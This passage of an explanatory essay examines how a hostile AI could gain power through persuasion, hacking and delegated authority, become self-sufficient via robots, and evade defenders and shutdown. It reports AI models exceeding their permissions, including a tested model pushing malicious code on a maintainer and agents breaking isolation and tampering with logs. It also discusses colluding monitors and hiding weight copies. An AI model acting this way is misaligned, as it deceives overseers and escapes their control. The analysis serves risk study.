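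Participants who used the covert version were also somewhat more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it. The researchers didn't train a model specifically to persuade. A company determined to influence people could, but pushing harder would also make the attempt easier to detect.

Kalla had also worked on one of the more alarming laboratory studies, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which found in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. The results are compatible because the survey experiments measure how well AI argues once someone is listening, while the field experiment also measures how often people listen. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, notes that every campaign and intelligence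 agency can already use these models, yet he finds no evidence that they work in the real world. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, agrees more tentatively that the advantage probably doesn't extend outside the lab.

### Finding people who will help

A hostile system might need to persuade only an engineer to ignore an alarm or a manager to sign a contract. Such people may already be asking it for advice, which would make it much easier to bring up the subject, the covert chatbot's main difficulty. For reasons of this kind, Linch (2026) argues in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* that persuasion may be crucial to many of the earliest routes to takeover. However, an engineer with professional duties, colleagues and a job to lose may be harder to persuade than people discussing basic income, who hold their views on it loosely. No experiment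 has measured how often AI could persuade someone to violate such duties.

The system could also look for people who need little persuading. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine, from manipulation, which deceives them. Karnofsky's list of ways to recruit allies includes deception, threats, blackmail and honest offers of a better position after the takeover. If one person in 10,000 would knowingly help, a system that approached a million people would find about 100 helpers, but the other 999,900 could report it. The system would take less risk by hiring people for ordinary work without telling them what it was for, as companies routinely do with contractors.

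Early forms of this already exist. In *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) mentions reports that state-linked groups have used AI to create false identities and get hired as IT workers by Western companies. It also describes how, during its own testing in the summer of 2026, a model that was supposed to solve a cybersecurity challenge went beyond what it was allowed to do and tried to persuade the volunteer maintainer of some open-source software to accept malicious code. Nobody had told it to approach a real person. One incident is little evidence of how often this would happen or succeed, but the model combined persuasion with hacking just as AIs do in takeover scenarios.

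### Breaking into computers

AI systems can now carry out long attacks on simulated networks by themselves. In the spring of 2026, AISI tested models on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to compromise. A version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The Anthropic model also solved a second network, which no earlier model had solved, in 3 of 10 attempts. Both tests measured what models can do when there are no defenders to respond.

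In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude in cyberattacks on about 30 organisations. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people stepped in only for a few important decisions. The attacks succeeded in a few cases. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, which slowed the attackers down.

*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) observed "a marked rise" in such attacks from September 2026. Attackers were combining security-testing software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. This made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the agency found that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and gained no ability that a typical attacker would otherwise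 lack. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports the agency's view that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

That finding is reassuring about the attacks, but less so about the victims, because many organisations still don't install updates or restrict access despite having known for years that they should. An attacker running as thousands of copies can try every organisation and only needs to get into the careless ones. The finding is also about criminals with cheap tools, whose attacks aren't a good guide to what the most capable models could do.

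A week later, the NCSC sounded more worried after two models solved AISI's hardest hacking test, in which the designers had planted no flaw for them to find. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the agency as calling this "a significant step up in cyber capability". The agency advised organisations to expose less of their equipment to the internet and to install urgent updates within hours. It had already warned in November of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, according to NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026). These warnings don't settle whether defenders can use the same models to repair flaws faster than attackers find them.

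Hacking into computers can give an AI system money, passwords and secrets, but is less useful for finding somewhere to run. A large model needs several specialised chips with very fast connections between them. Millions of hijacked home computers could therefore send messages or join an attack, but they couldn't run many copies of the model. The copies would need space in data centres, whose owners have good reason to check what their expensive chips are doing.

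### Receiving authority

People may give an AI system much of what it would otherwise have to steal. Karnofsky expects companies to use AI systems in most parts of the economy, including to make high-level decisions and control robots and weapons, because it is profitable. A hostile system would only have to behave well while its responsibilities grew.

Some direct evidence suggests that people supervise AI less closely as they get used to it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how people use Claude Code, a programming agent that can ask for permission before each action. New users let it act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They had apparently moved from approving every step to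 watching for trouble, which saves a lot of time but works only if they can recognise trouble.

Armies have more reason to be careful, but they also value speed. US policy requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person can have the final decision and give it little thought. In *"Lavender"* (+972 Magazine, 2024), Yuval Abraham reported that Israeli intelligence officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a computer system marked as a target in Gaza. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said that analysts examined each target independently. If the officers' account is right, whoever controlled the system's output would have had considerable influence over whom the army attacked, even though the system had no formal authority.

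In July 2025, the US defence department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Most military uses of language models involve documents, analysis and planning rather than commanding troops, but they bring the models close to commanders.

People can still take back authority they have delegated to an AI, by cancelling its access or refusing an order once they learn where it came from. Delegation becomes permanent only if they can no longer manage without the system, or if it has used its position to obtain something they can't withdraw. There is ample evidence that people delegate more and more to AI, but no known case of an AI system keeping important powers after its owners tried to take those powers away.

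### Taking and being given

Of these routes, intrusion has the strongest evidence, because AI systems have succeeded at it both in controlled tests and in attacks on real organisations. It is also the main way to take things without anyone's consent. Evidence that AI systems can persuade people is strong in the laboratory but weak outside it. In tests of running businesses, AI systems did poorly at first but have improved. None of these routes has yet given an AI system lasting control over anything important.

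A system can also seize some things that people haven't given it. It can copy a password or transfer cryptocurrency in seconds, and the owner may never recover the money. Authority is harder to seize. A system can send instructions in a chief executive's name, but anyone who asks the chief executive about them could expose the deception.

An AI agent that handles a company's email, software and payments already has the access an intruder would try to steal, and it sends messages from an address that staff trust. It could misuse that access without breaking in, and the security practices the NCSC recommends mostly guard against outsiders. A hostile agent would still have to hide what it was doing from the company.

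## Could an AI system keep itself running without people?

An AI system that controlled a company's email, software and payments would still depend on people to maintain its hardware. Technicians replace chips when they fail, and other workers run the power stations and repair the power lines. Making new chips takes a long chain of industries that starts with quartz mining. If everyone died tomorrow, most power stations would shut down or run out of fuel within days or weeks, and data centres would stop once their backup generators ran out of fuel. An AI system that killed everyone before machines could do this work would therefore stop running too.

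In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems and supporting machinery that could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. To survive, the systems would have to maintain, repair and eventually replace their chips, buildings and power supply, probably with large numbers of robots. They could grow for a while by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. To grow further, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build more data centres and power stations. In the long run they would also have to replace materials that ran out, cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and prepare for dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

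Under this definition, an AI system that could run a power station through robots isn't self-sufficient while people still run the power stations and there are few robots. Cotra expects the gap between having the ability and being self-sufficient to be short, because AI companies and their suppliers would race to automate. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

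No industry can yet run without people. Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, notes that removing them from any major sector would always have stopped its output completely. Tractors and harvesters greatly increase what a farmer can produce, but they would stand still without farmers. Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point when machines can produce anything at all in a sector by themselves, however slowly. She thinks AI research is close to adequacy and expects chip and power production to take longer.

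An AI system's dependence on people deters it from causing a catastrophe only if it understands that dependence and aims to keep running. A model that believed it was playing a video game, as in Amodei's example, might cause a catastrophe that also ended its own existence. A system with a goal it could achieve within a week might do the same.

### Ten years or fifty

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree by decades about when AI could become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years, and has written that it might happen within five. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 to 20 percent.

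Lee bases his forecast largely on the robots he has written about. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where Starship was delivering lunches with small wheeled robots that drove at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee doesn't think they needed a major breakthrough. He suspects that the work of making them reliable, the cost of maintenance staff and thin profit margins slowed their spread. Waymo's self-driving taxis basically work too, but building enough of them and getting permission to run them will still take years.

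Cotra expects companies to automate physical and mental work at the same time, and AI systems to become much more intelligent during that period. She accepts that today's humanoid robots aren't very useful, but the two disagree about why.

### Bad hands or bad brains

Cotra thinks robots are held back mainly by their software, as self-driving cars were. Lee thinks their hardware also falls well short. The human hand has many touch sensors and can move very precisely, and picking something up without crushing it takes the right amount of force. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that no sensors can yet record what a hand feels, so nobody can collect the data to train a robot's sense of touch. The usual reply is that robots could use other sensors, as self-driving cars use radar and lasers to make up for their cameras' weaknesses.

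If Cotra is right, a better model should make existing robots much more capable. A test by the robotics company XDOF suggests that it does. 量子位's Chinese technology report *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) describes the test, in which AI models operated two-armed robots on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6 percent of the time, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

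Other tests show the same rapid improvement. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the odds that the best robot-control system will beat an older reference system. Those odds grew 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026 and more than ninefold in the next three months. General language models now hold the top two places, ahead of every system designed for robots. This is good evidence for Cotra's view that broadly trained models can learn physical work, although Playground also finds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

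Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which models controlled a simulated humanoid with three-fingered hands. Each model practised a task five times, kept only its notes and code, and then tried the task in ten new rooms. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts across ten tasks, and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, working an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

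Results from robots with good artificial hands are just as uneven. According to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, a robot unscrewed a light bulb in 92 percent of attempts but installed one in only 36 percent, and it tied a rubbish bag in 44 percent. Maintenance involves many such tasks, and a robot that can take a machine apart but can't reliably put it back together isn't much use for repairs.

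Speed is another weakness, since a system that writes many times faster than people speak can still be slower than a person at picking up a cup. Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that when GPT-6 Astra controls a robot arm directly, it has to stop for several seconds to think about each movement. It is also far too large to run on the robot itself, so the robot would probably need a smaller model if its connection failed.

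### From a trial to a working factory

Robots do best when the work hardly varies. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind and the robot maker Apptronik tested a humanoid on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot picked metal brackets from bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed, with a success rate of 96 percent. Google DeepMind called the trial a proof of concept and didn't disclose the number of attempts, the length of the trial or whether the robot kept up with the line.

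If such a robot handled one part a minute with a 96 percent success rate, it would fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift, and someone would have to deal with each failure. Lee expects most automation to look like this, with machines doing 95 to 99 percent of a job and people doing the rest. For most tasks, he says, a simpler machine bolted to the floor is cheaper and more durable than a humanoid, as long as a person brings it the parts. This arrangement can make a factory very productive without bringing it any closer to running unattended.

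Lee's other concern is durability. He contrasts a human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype robot that costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repairs after a few days. Robots could repair one another, but only if repairs take much less time than the robots spend working. If a robot breaks down after seven days of work and another needs one day to fix it, a seventh of robot labour goes into repairs. If the repair takes seven days, the robots have no time for anything else. Neither example includes the work of making spare parts.

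The recent tests measure whether a robot can do a task, so they don't answer this concern. Lee said he would change his mind if robots became cheap and easy to repair and their numbers rose quickly, even if their hands stayed poor. People could redesign machines with bigger knobs that such robots could turn.

### How long would it take to build enough robots?

Robot numbers are rising quickly. 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports that the market research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoid robots shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months. Other firms' counts differ. For the first half of the year, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists estimates ranging from 19,100 robots shipped worldwide to more than 30,000 shipped by Chinese companies alone.

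Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to somewhere between 100 million and a billion cheap, repairable robots. A simple calculation gives a similar answer. Growing from 10,000 robots to 100 million means multiplying the stock by 10,000, which takes

*log₂(10,000) ≈ 13.3 doublings.*

| Time per doubling | Time from 10,000 to 100 million robots |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 13.3 years |
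| 6 months | 6.6 years |
| 3 months | 3.3 years |
| 1 month | 1.1 years |
| 3 weeks | 9 months |

At one doubling a year, reaching a billion robots would take 16.6 years. The market researchers' estimates differ by less than a factor of two, so using a different one would change this by less than a year.

Counterpoint found that shipments of humanoid robots in the first half of 2026 were almost four times those of a year earlier, or a doubling about every six months. If that continued, the world would have 100 million humanoids well within Cotra's ten years. But industries often grow fastest when they are small, and few of these robots do the work that an AI system would need to keep itself running. More than 60 percent went into entertainment, education and data collection, 13 percent into manufacturing and 5 percent into logistics (杨, 2026, *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*).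 Factories and warehouses therefore received only about 4,000.

This calculation also depends on how long the robots last. If each robot lasted only a week instead of many years, the same production would support about 1/75 as many robots. At one doubling a year, making up the difference would take about six more years.

Kokotajlo expects growth to become much faster once superintelligent systems are in charge. In a 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he suggested that they would buy car factories, or partner with the owners, and convert the factories to build robots, as governments converted factories in wartime. Robots and cars probably need similar materials and components. The new robots would include vehicles, mining machines and factory equipment as well as humanoids, and would help build the next factories. Kokotajlo thinks the upper limit on growth is very high, because grass doubles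 in a few weeks with little more than sunlight and water, and algae double in hours.

Car factories are good evidence that production could grow faster than it does now. Grass is much weaker evidence. It shows that physics allows something to copy itself within weeks, but grass doesn't have to make computer chips, and nobody knows how to design a machine that copies itself in a similar way.

Nobody knows how many robots would be enough. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, and she wants someone to work out which jobs in AI production people still do. If ten million robots were enough, the stock would need to double only ten times.

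### What chip workers know

Robots would also need the skills of the workers they replace. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to get the factories working again, because much of the workers' knowledge is tacit. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know things like which settings prevent a particular fault on a particular machine. Lee expects many other industries to have the same problem.

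Cotra gives two reasons why AI systems might cope without people. Companies could train them on this work before anything happened to the workers, or the systems might become intelligent enough to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Whether companies would train them depends on how much they would gain from it. Lee points out that chip factories have probably automated most routine work already, so replacing the remaining staff might save some salaries without producing many more chips. Cotra answers that the largest chip manufacturer, TSMC, can't expand fast enough to meet the demand she expects from AI companies. Lee agrees that building more factories would be profitable, and suggests that expansion may be slow because Taiwanese workers' knowledge is hard to pass on. If he is right, companies have a strong reason to get that knowledge into AI systems.

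When Collier asked about all the industries that supply chip factories, Cotra said that general-purpose robots would probably do most of the work in them. She compared the robots to language models, which learned programming, conversation and essay writing at about the same time because companies trained them on a very broad range of text. One weakness of this comparison is that people had already written that text, while nobody has a comparable record of how workers repair pumps and clear blocked conveyor belts.

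Lee's thought experiment is strongest as an argument against a sudden catastrophe. A system that planned ahead could keep the chip workers alive and at work until it had learned what they know. Even after a catastrophe, it might not need new chips right away. If 5 percent of existing chips failed each year, 60 percent would still work after ten years, as long as the system could keep them cool and powered. But the electricity would fail much sooner. A small system might survive by running a few salvaged chips on solar panels and batteries and then, with nobody left to stop it, spend decades rebuilding.

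Cotra allows that AI systems without enough robots might find a creative solution of this kind. The system would then need only a few capable robots at first instead of a complete industry. But those robots would have to connect panels, replace parts and repair one another without help, and current robots often fail at simpler jobs.

### A technology more like biology

Lee gives a 10 to 20 percent chance of "never", partly because steel and plastic may never match the human body. A cut finger heals by itself, and no factory can make a robot that heals itself the same way. People have built aircraft that outperform birds in some respects, but they are nowhere near building an artificial bird that can land on a branch and use as little energy as a real one.

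Cotra draws a different conclusion from the same observation that living things are very good at repairing and copying themselves. She thinks very intelligent AI systems might develop a technology based on biology instead of relying on robots. They would direct people and robots in laboratories until they had small machines that could reproduce. She imagines AI systems eventually running on something like bacteria, which copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

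Machines that grow and heal would solve several problems at once, since they need neither chip factories nor repair crews. Lee doesn't rule them out, but he thinks they might take decades to develop, and slow experiments would limit even an AI that thinks very fast. There is much less evidence for this route than for robots. It is mainly a reason not to treat the number of robots as the only sign that AI is approaching self-sufficiency.

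### Ruling while people do the work

An AI system wouldn't have to be self-sufficient to take control. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take and keep control of the world while people still did essential physical work. Lee accepts a version of this. He imagines a society in which an AI makes all the important decisions and people wear cameras, along with earpieces that tell them exactly what to do. He thinks this would be possible in theory a decade or more before robots could affordably do everything people do, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

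An AI that instructed people through earpieces would also need fewer trained workers. Kokotajlo describes unskilled people building factories while a superintelligence watches through their phones and tells them where each part goes. This should work well for assembly, where a camera shows most of what matters, but it would work less well for jobs that depend on touch or practice, such as welding.

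Cotra asked whether a thousand people might be enough to keep an AI system running if machines did almost everything else. Lee thought it would take tens of millions. People climb telephone poles, crawl under buildings to connect cables and fix problems in remote mines, and a worker in Virginia can't help with a breakdown in Chile. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. Forty million would be about one person in 200. These workers would need food, housing and medical care, so the AI system would have to keep a much larger society going.

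An AI system that depended on so many people would be vulnerable, since they could refuse to work or damage the machines. But most would have reasons to keep working. Power station engineers, for example, supply hospitals and homes as well as data centres, and they have families to support. Those who knew that an AI system was in charge would have to refuse together, because the system could replace or punish a few who acted alone. Human rulers have always depended on the labour of people who could have overthrown them, and many have stayed in power for decades.

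The number of people the system needs therefore affects extinction and loss of control differently. To kill everyone and survive, a system must be able to run without people, or at least rebuild from what they leave behind. To stay in control, it only needs enough people to keep working for it. If Lee is right about the decade between the two, there could be a long period in which a system could take over but could not yet survive killing everyone.

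The system could also use that period to end its dependence on people by having them build their robot replacements. As fewer people were needed, refusing to work would become less effective. Cotra thinks the threat changes once only thousands or hundreds of people are essential, because a small group of willing or coerced helpers could then keep the system running.

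## Could governments, defenders and other AI systems stop it?

As long as a hostile AI system needs human workers, it will depend on potential opponents to run its power stations. Whether its opponents could stop it depends largely on how far ahead of them it is. A system with a lead of many years might defeat all of them combined, but one only slightly better than its nearest rival would face governments and companies with tools almost as good as its own.

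### How much is a lead worth?

Leads in AI are currently short. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a May 2026 estimate that openly available models trail the best closed ones by four months. If progress is steady, a rival four months behind has a slightly older model. If AI research sped up tenfold, the leader would make 40 months of progress at today's pace in those four months, about as much as was made between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and the models of summer 2026. The rival might speed up too, four months later, so the lead would still be four months. But for a while the leader's opponents would be more than three years of normal progress behind, and the leader could use that time to stop them from catching up.

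In the 2014 discussion under Katja Grace's summary of Bostrom, Christiano said that if the ability to do AI research suddenly became far more valuable than anything else, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might end up with 90 percent. He thought this unlikely, and even less likely if people saw it coming. He also accepted that a sophisticated AI might do fairly well in an all-out conflict with an unprepared world, but said he would be surprised if the world were still unprepared once human-level AI looked plausible.

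### A sudden jump or gradual progress

MIRI's argument in *The Problem* relies on AI abilities rising quickly from below human level to far above it. Critics answer that this has rarely happened. In chess, Go, essay writing and recognising pictures of dogs, machines spent years between being useful and being clearly better than experts. A defender of MIRI's statement conceded that its wording was exaggerated, but argued that skilled people are far below the limit of what is possible, so machines that catch up with them usually overtake them.

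The critics largely agree with that, but they object that MIRI leaves out the years before superintelligence. If systems about as good as professionals at programming, computer security and AI research exist for several of those years, superintelligence will arrive in a world that already uses them. People will have seen many of these systems' failures and will be using some of the systems to guard the others. One critic guessed that three such years would make a takeover about a third as likely.

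MIRI's side replied with a comparison to raising a dragon in a city. Whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow up, its owners must eventually rely on what they learned from a small dragon to control one that can burn the city down. Having a hundred dragons with different owners doesn't remove the problem. The critics answered that lessons often carry over, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. They accepted that lessons are much less certain to carry over if a system behaves well only because it can't yet win.

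This exchange is mostly about whether people can prevent misalignment. Gradual progress still helps if one system is already hostile, because its opponents will have systems of similar ability. Progress so far looks gradual and uneven. Models can prove famous theorems but can't load a washing machine. Chan and colleagues note that AI could become superhuman in areas such as mathematics and hacking long before it does so in general, which would give society more time to respond. However, superhuman hacking would be dangerous even if AI were not yet superhuman in general.

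### AI that speeds up AI research

The strongest reason to expect a large lead is that AI systems increasingly do the work of improving AI. Chips take years to design and manufacture, but a company can use better software almost immediately. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether AI systems that did all AI research could keep accelerating progress with a fixed stock of chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems matched expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

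Adding researchers speeds up progress, but each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. Economists compare the two effects with a number *r*, the returns to research effort, which is how many times the output of the AI workforce doubles each time total research effort doubles. Progress eventually slows down if *r* is below 1, continues at the same rate if *r* is exactly 1, and accelerates if *r* is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed it, progress would be ten times faster than today within about a year and a half of full automation.

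Automation of AI research is incomplete but growing fast. Anthropic reported that in August 2026, AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 percent in March.

The best outside evidence about the effect on progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a combined index of AI tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5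 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

The estimate is uncertain. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. But he reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

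Doubling the pace makes a four-month lead worth eight months of progress at the old rate, which doesn't transform the lead by itself. The concern is that the pace will keep rising, and METR's report persuaded several forecasters that it will. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), members of the AI Futures Project calculate that AI had sped up Anthropic's overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Their models had put the chance of so large an effect by November at less than 4 percent. All of them now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Before the update, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave only a 50 percent chance of this before 2029. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent.

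These forecasts have changed a lot within a year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI had progressed at about 65 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, the group's scenario of a rapid takeoff. They later raised this to about 75 percent. By November, they thought the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. The two comparisons measure different things, but such a large change, based mainly on one uncertain estimate, is a reason not to rely too heavily on the new dates.

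Christiano has also become more worried. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now considers an AI takeover possible within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause. This is consistent with his 2014 statement that a decisive advantage would require a very fast jump in capability, because he now thinks such a jump may be close.

### Computing limits

The main counter-argument is that AI researchers need chips for their experiments as well as for their thinking. AI companies appear to spend about two-thirds of their research money on computing power. In a standard economic formula, research output would then be

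*L^(1/3) × K^(2/3)*

where *L* is thinking and *K* is the computing power available for experiments. If *K* is fixed, doubling the amount of thinking raises output by only 26 percent, and the effective value of *r* falls to a third. The estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.63. Automation would still bring a burst of progress, but the burst would fade.

Whether this formula is right depends on how large the experiments have to be, and nobody outside the companies has the data to settle that. Chan and colleagues accept that, on the limited data available, a software explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They also note that researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments. Forethought adds that experiments need less computing power as algorithms improve, and estimates that the amount needed for a given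 result halves about every six months.

Training time also limits how fast AI can improve. A large run can last three months or more, which allows at most four successive generations in a year, however clever the researchers are. Developers can keep improving a model after its main training run, but it is unclear by how much. As with any research, only a limited number of copies of an AI can usefully work on the same problem at once.

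Tadepalli (2026) shows in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that an explosion needs two kinds of progress. AI systems must become capable of a larger share of research tasks, or the tasks left to humans will limit the pace of research. They must also become more efficient, or each automated task will get less computing power as more tasks share the same chips. Each kind of progress has its own version of *r*, and both must exceed 1. Tadepalli's best estimates are 3.45 for capability and just 1.07 for efficiency. When he varied the inputs within their plausible ranges, an explosion occurred in 49 percent of the simulations. It occurred in none of those with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of those with the fastest.

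Tadepalli leaves out the computing power that training and experiments need, so 49 percent is probably too high if either is a serious constraint. He also holds the number of chips fixed, although companies keep buying more. An explosion is therefore a real possibility but far from certain. Without one, faster research might still make a lead of months worth a year or two, a serious advantage but a much smaller one than MIRI imagines.

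### Would other AI systems help?

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro suggested in a 2007 talk, according to a reader's transcript, that people probably couldn't monitor AI systems that think faster than they do, but that other AI systems could. He imagined a large community of people and AI systems under a constitution, in which every member had an interest in stopping rule-breakers.

Monitoring by several AI systems works only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of ten monitors has a 30 percent chance of noticing a plot. If their chances are independent, at least one will notice 97 percent of the time (1 − 0.7^10). If they are copies of one model and share its blind spots, ten may be no better than one. Chan and colleagues say that using AI systems reliably for oversight is an unsolved problem and that recent models have become harder to oversee. They also warn that a misaligned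 system doing AI research might "poison" its successors, for instance by giving them its own goals. Monitors built from those successors would then be working toward the same goals as the system they were meant to catch.

Copies of one system can work together against instructions. In the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, about 1,200 agents had orders to complete security tests in isolation. They set up a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet, broke into Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of their actions. These agents came from one company and had similar tasks, so the incident is much weaker evidence that systems from rival companies would cooperate.

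Two misaligned systems with different goals might both gain from removing people's power to switch them off, but each would then face a rival that people could no longer restrain. Either might do better by exposing the other's plans in return for more computing power or a promise to keep it running. People could encourage this by making such promises credible, though they would have trouble checking accusations between systems cleverer than themselves. Rival systems are most useful to people when they are close in ability. A system far ahead of the others wouldn't need an ally, and the others might gain more by joining it than by resisting.

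### Attack and defence

Defenders will have AI tools even if no AI system takes their side. Chan and colleagues expect attack and defence to keep pace with each other best in digital work, where both can move at the speed of AI. In biology, the attacker has a large advantage. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to make a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each recipient.

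Computer security is more balanced, but small differences in how thoroughly defenders work can have large effects. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker has a 50 percent chance of finding each. If each flaw has a 95 percent chance of having already been repaired, the attacker still has about a 92 percent chance of finding one that works. If the chance of repair is 99.9 percent, the attacker's chance falls to about 5 percent. AI could help defenders reach the higher repair rate, since they can search their own code before releasing it and attackers often can't, though a repair protects only those who install it.

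Defenders' chances also depend on who gets the best models first. Companies use new systems internally before anyone else has them. If the hostile system is the newest model inside a leading company, outside defenders will have older models, and the company's own defenders may be relying on the hostile one.

### Shutting down the data centres

People could cut off the AI's electricity. Data centres are large, fixed buildings that use a lot of power, and an AI can't run on chips that are switched off. Being able to cut the power is probably people's greatest physical advantage, but to use it they have to know that something is wrong and which machines to switch off.

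Destroying every copy of the model would be harder than stopping it from running. A model such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, which take up 800 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte each and fit on one ordinary drive. A hidden copy does nothing until somebody loads it onto suitable chips, so a shutdown would have to last until people could check the remaining data centres, or at least control access to them.

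A general shutdown of data centres would also disrupt payments, hospital records and communications, so officials would hesitate to order one on a suspicion. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend preparing more selective measures, such as procedures agreed with data centre operators for pausing particular AI research workloads. They also suggest running some evaluations and automated research on networks with no outside connection. These measures would make early action much less disruptive, but a government could pause only the machines within its reach. If copies of the AI were running in several countries, each government would need the others to act too, and might suspect them of keeping their own systems on.

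### Armies and nuclear weapons

An army that knew which buildings housed the system could destroy them with ordinary missiles. Christiano thought in 2014 that AI looked better suited to productive work than to war, which needs large investments in soldiers and equipment.

Armed forces are much less useful against an opponent they can't locate or recognise. Nuclear threats work against governments that have cities to lose, but a system with copies in several countries might care little about losing any one copy. If some of the copies were in a nuclear-armed state, attacking them could start a war with that state. Another reader of Grace's summary suggested that a hostile AI would deliberately damage its opponents' ability to coordinate, as the Italian mafia combined legitimate businesses and theft with influence over the police. Two governments that blamed each other for the AI's actions would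 be much easier for it to deal with than an alliance. Chan and colleagues note that the prospect of a decisive military advantage could itself lead rival states to threaten or attack one another.

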